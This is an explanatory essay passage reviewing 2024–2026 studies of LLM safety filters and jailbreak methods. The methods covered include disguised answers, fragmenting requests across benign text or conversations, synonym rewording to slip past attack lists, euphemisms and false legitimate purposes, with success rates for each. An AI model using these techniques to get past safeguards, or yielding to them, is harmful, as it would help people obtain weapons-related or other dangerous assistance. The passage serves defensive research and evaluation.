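A filter can still hinder determined users, because the disguises they use to evade it can make the model less accurate. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes attacks on filters that Anthropic used to block help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Some attackers scattered pieces of a forbidden request through a longer harmless text, and others had the model disguise its answer. When the researchers applied two such disguises to difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49%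 with one and to 32.3% with the other. Guessing among the four possible answers would score about 25%. Attackers may find disguises that do less damage, and stronger models may handle the same ones better.

The earlier filters judged prompts and answers separately. When Cunningham and colleagues had one classifier judge each answer together with its request, the rate of serious failures fell by about half, from 13 in 695,000 attempts to 2 in 226,000, though two failures are too few to measure the new rate precisely.

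In the final system, a small classifier reads the model's internal activations during every conversation and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier. The system refused only 0.05% of real traffic. Testers found one serious failure in about 198,000 attempts, over an estimated 1,736 hours. Since the small classifier uses activations, the theorems about external filters don't directly apply to it.

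*GuardrailAgent* (2026) shows how a simple list can contribute to a layered defense. Its first layer compares each prompt with a collection of known attacks. The researchers replaced words in 1,440 attack prompts with synonyms for up to 20 rounds, stopping when a prompt no longer resembled the collection. Of these prompts, 16.1% got past the first layer, 3.3% also got past the second, and 1.4% made the model misbehave. With their original wording, 4.9% had succeeded. The rewording may have removed some of what made the prompts effective. It was designed only to evade the list, so an attacker who tested each new wording against the whole system would probably do better.

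### Literal and reworded requests

Safety training can cover wordings that no list contains, but evaluations from 2026 suggest that it does so only partly.

*Stop Testing Attacks, Start Diagnosing Defenses* (Dhahbi and Thimmaraju, 2026) tested three leading models from 2025 with 81 harmful requests, each in several versions. A complete harmful answer scores 1, an answer with most of the information scores two thirds, and a refusal that reveals some details scores one third. The table shows the average score in percent.

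| Form of the request | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal | 7 | 7 | 21 |
| Disguised spelling | 7 | 5 | 15 |
| Euphemisms | 16 | 15 | 34 |
| A legitimate-sounding purpose | 62 | 45 | 72 |

Disguised spelling gets past a plain word list but did not get requests past these services. Euphemisms helped somewhat, and stating a different purpose helped far more. The services may combine trained refusals with hidden filters, so it is unclear from the results which of them stopped a request.

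The last row probably overstates the danger, because complete harmful answers to these requests were much rarer, at 7%, 3% and 33%. Some of the partial answers may also have been reasonable replies to the stated purpose. The AI judge that made these distinctions was Claude Sonnet 4, one of the models under test.

*Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) tested six models that people run on their own computers, with and without defenses that alter or check the prompt. The 100 attack prompts were fluent, without strange spellings or strings of nonsense. With no added defense, four models refused all 100, while Phi-4 complied with 24 and Granite 4.1 with 56. The average success rate was 13.3% with no added defense and ranged from 10.7% to 16.0% across five defenses, so the choice of model mattered much more than the choice of defense.

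One of these defenses flags statistically unusual text. It flagged none of the attacks, yet the attacks' average success rate in its test was 1.8 points lower than with no defense, and the rate for Phi-4 was 13 points lower. A filter that flags nothing can't cause such a drop, so the results must vary considerably between runs or between judgments, and small differences between the other defenses mean little. Gemma 4 refused every prompt at first but complied with 5% of the prompts in this test, so its perfect score was partly luck.

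Ordinary rewording can have little effect on a model trained to judge meaning. *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (2026) tested guard models, separate models that classify requests or actions as safe or unsafe, on six types of English paraphrase. Paraphrasing changed their verdicts no more than random variation did. Only one guard caught fewer harmful cases with any type of paraphrase, a drop of 1.3 percentage points.

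*OpenSafeIntent* (2026) found much less consistency in chat models. The researchers asked questions that have both harmless and harmful uses, each in five wordings. On average, all five answers were safe for only 53% of the questions. The other 47% include questions that always got an unsafe answer, so wording didn't cause every failure. For some models, such as GPT-5.4, many of these questions seem to lie close to the boundary between answering and refusing, where a small change in wording can change whether the model answers.

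### Trained models and harmless pieces

Training can teach a model to recognize a forbidden request in new words, which addresses much of the re-encoding problem. Combination is harder to address, because each request may be harmless in any wording. Glukhov and colleagues give the example of a user who requests ordinary functions in separate conversations and then assembles them into a malicious program. *Position* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024), a later version of the argument, explicitly includes alignment among the safeguards that this approach can bypass.

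The user still has to know how the pieces fit together. Someone who asks a model for single letters in the right order must already know the forbidden text, so they learn nothing from the answers. Combination is dangerous when the pieces contain knowledge or work that the user lacks, and Glukhov and colleagues say this has to be assessed case by case. They also acknowledge that their results describe worst cases.

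*Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) tested how harmless the pieces look. The researchers used software to split 253 harmful tasks into smaller ones and showed each piece separately to three guard models, which classified 96.5% to 97.3% of the pieces as benign. The researchers had designed the tasks to be easy to split, so these figures don't apply to harmful tasks in general. But they show that judging meaning instead of words doesn't help much when no single piece contains the harmful meaning.

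*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) considers tasks that a service refuses when asked directly and that an attacker can't complete without the service, but whose pieces the service should allow. By definition, even a perfectly trained model with no memory of other conversations would answer every piece correctly and still help complete the task. Refusing the pieces would mean refusing the many people who have good reason to ask for them.

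A model has more context when the pieces stay in one conversation, but current training often fails there too. Pratap and colleagues split harmful goals over four turns while a monitor checked the conversation after each turn. The attacks succeeded 42.1% of the time on average. Among the four models that had refused every single-turn attack, success rates ranged from 5% to 76%. These conversations were different from the single-turn prompts, so splitting may not explain the whole increase.

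Some newer defenses therefore keep records outside the model. *Magnet* (2026) examines what a user has accumulated over several sessions to find combinations that are more worrying than any single answer, so the service must know which sessions belong to the same person. *TwinGate* (2026) is designed for traffic that can't be traced to individual users, and checks each new request against the history of all requests. It has to find a few related requests among a very large number of innocent ones, many of which also resemble each other.

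Another approach limits how much forbidden information a user can infer from all the answers together. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (2024) defines such a limit and presents a method that guarantees it by adding randomness to the responses. The guarantee makes the model less useful, because the information that would complete a harmful task is often what an honest user needs.
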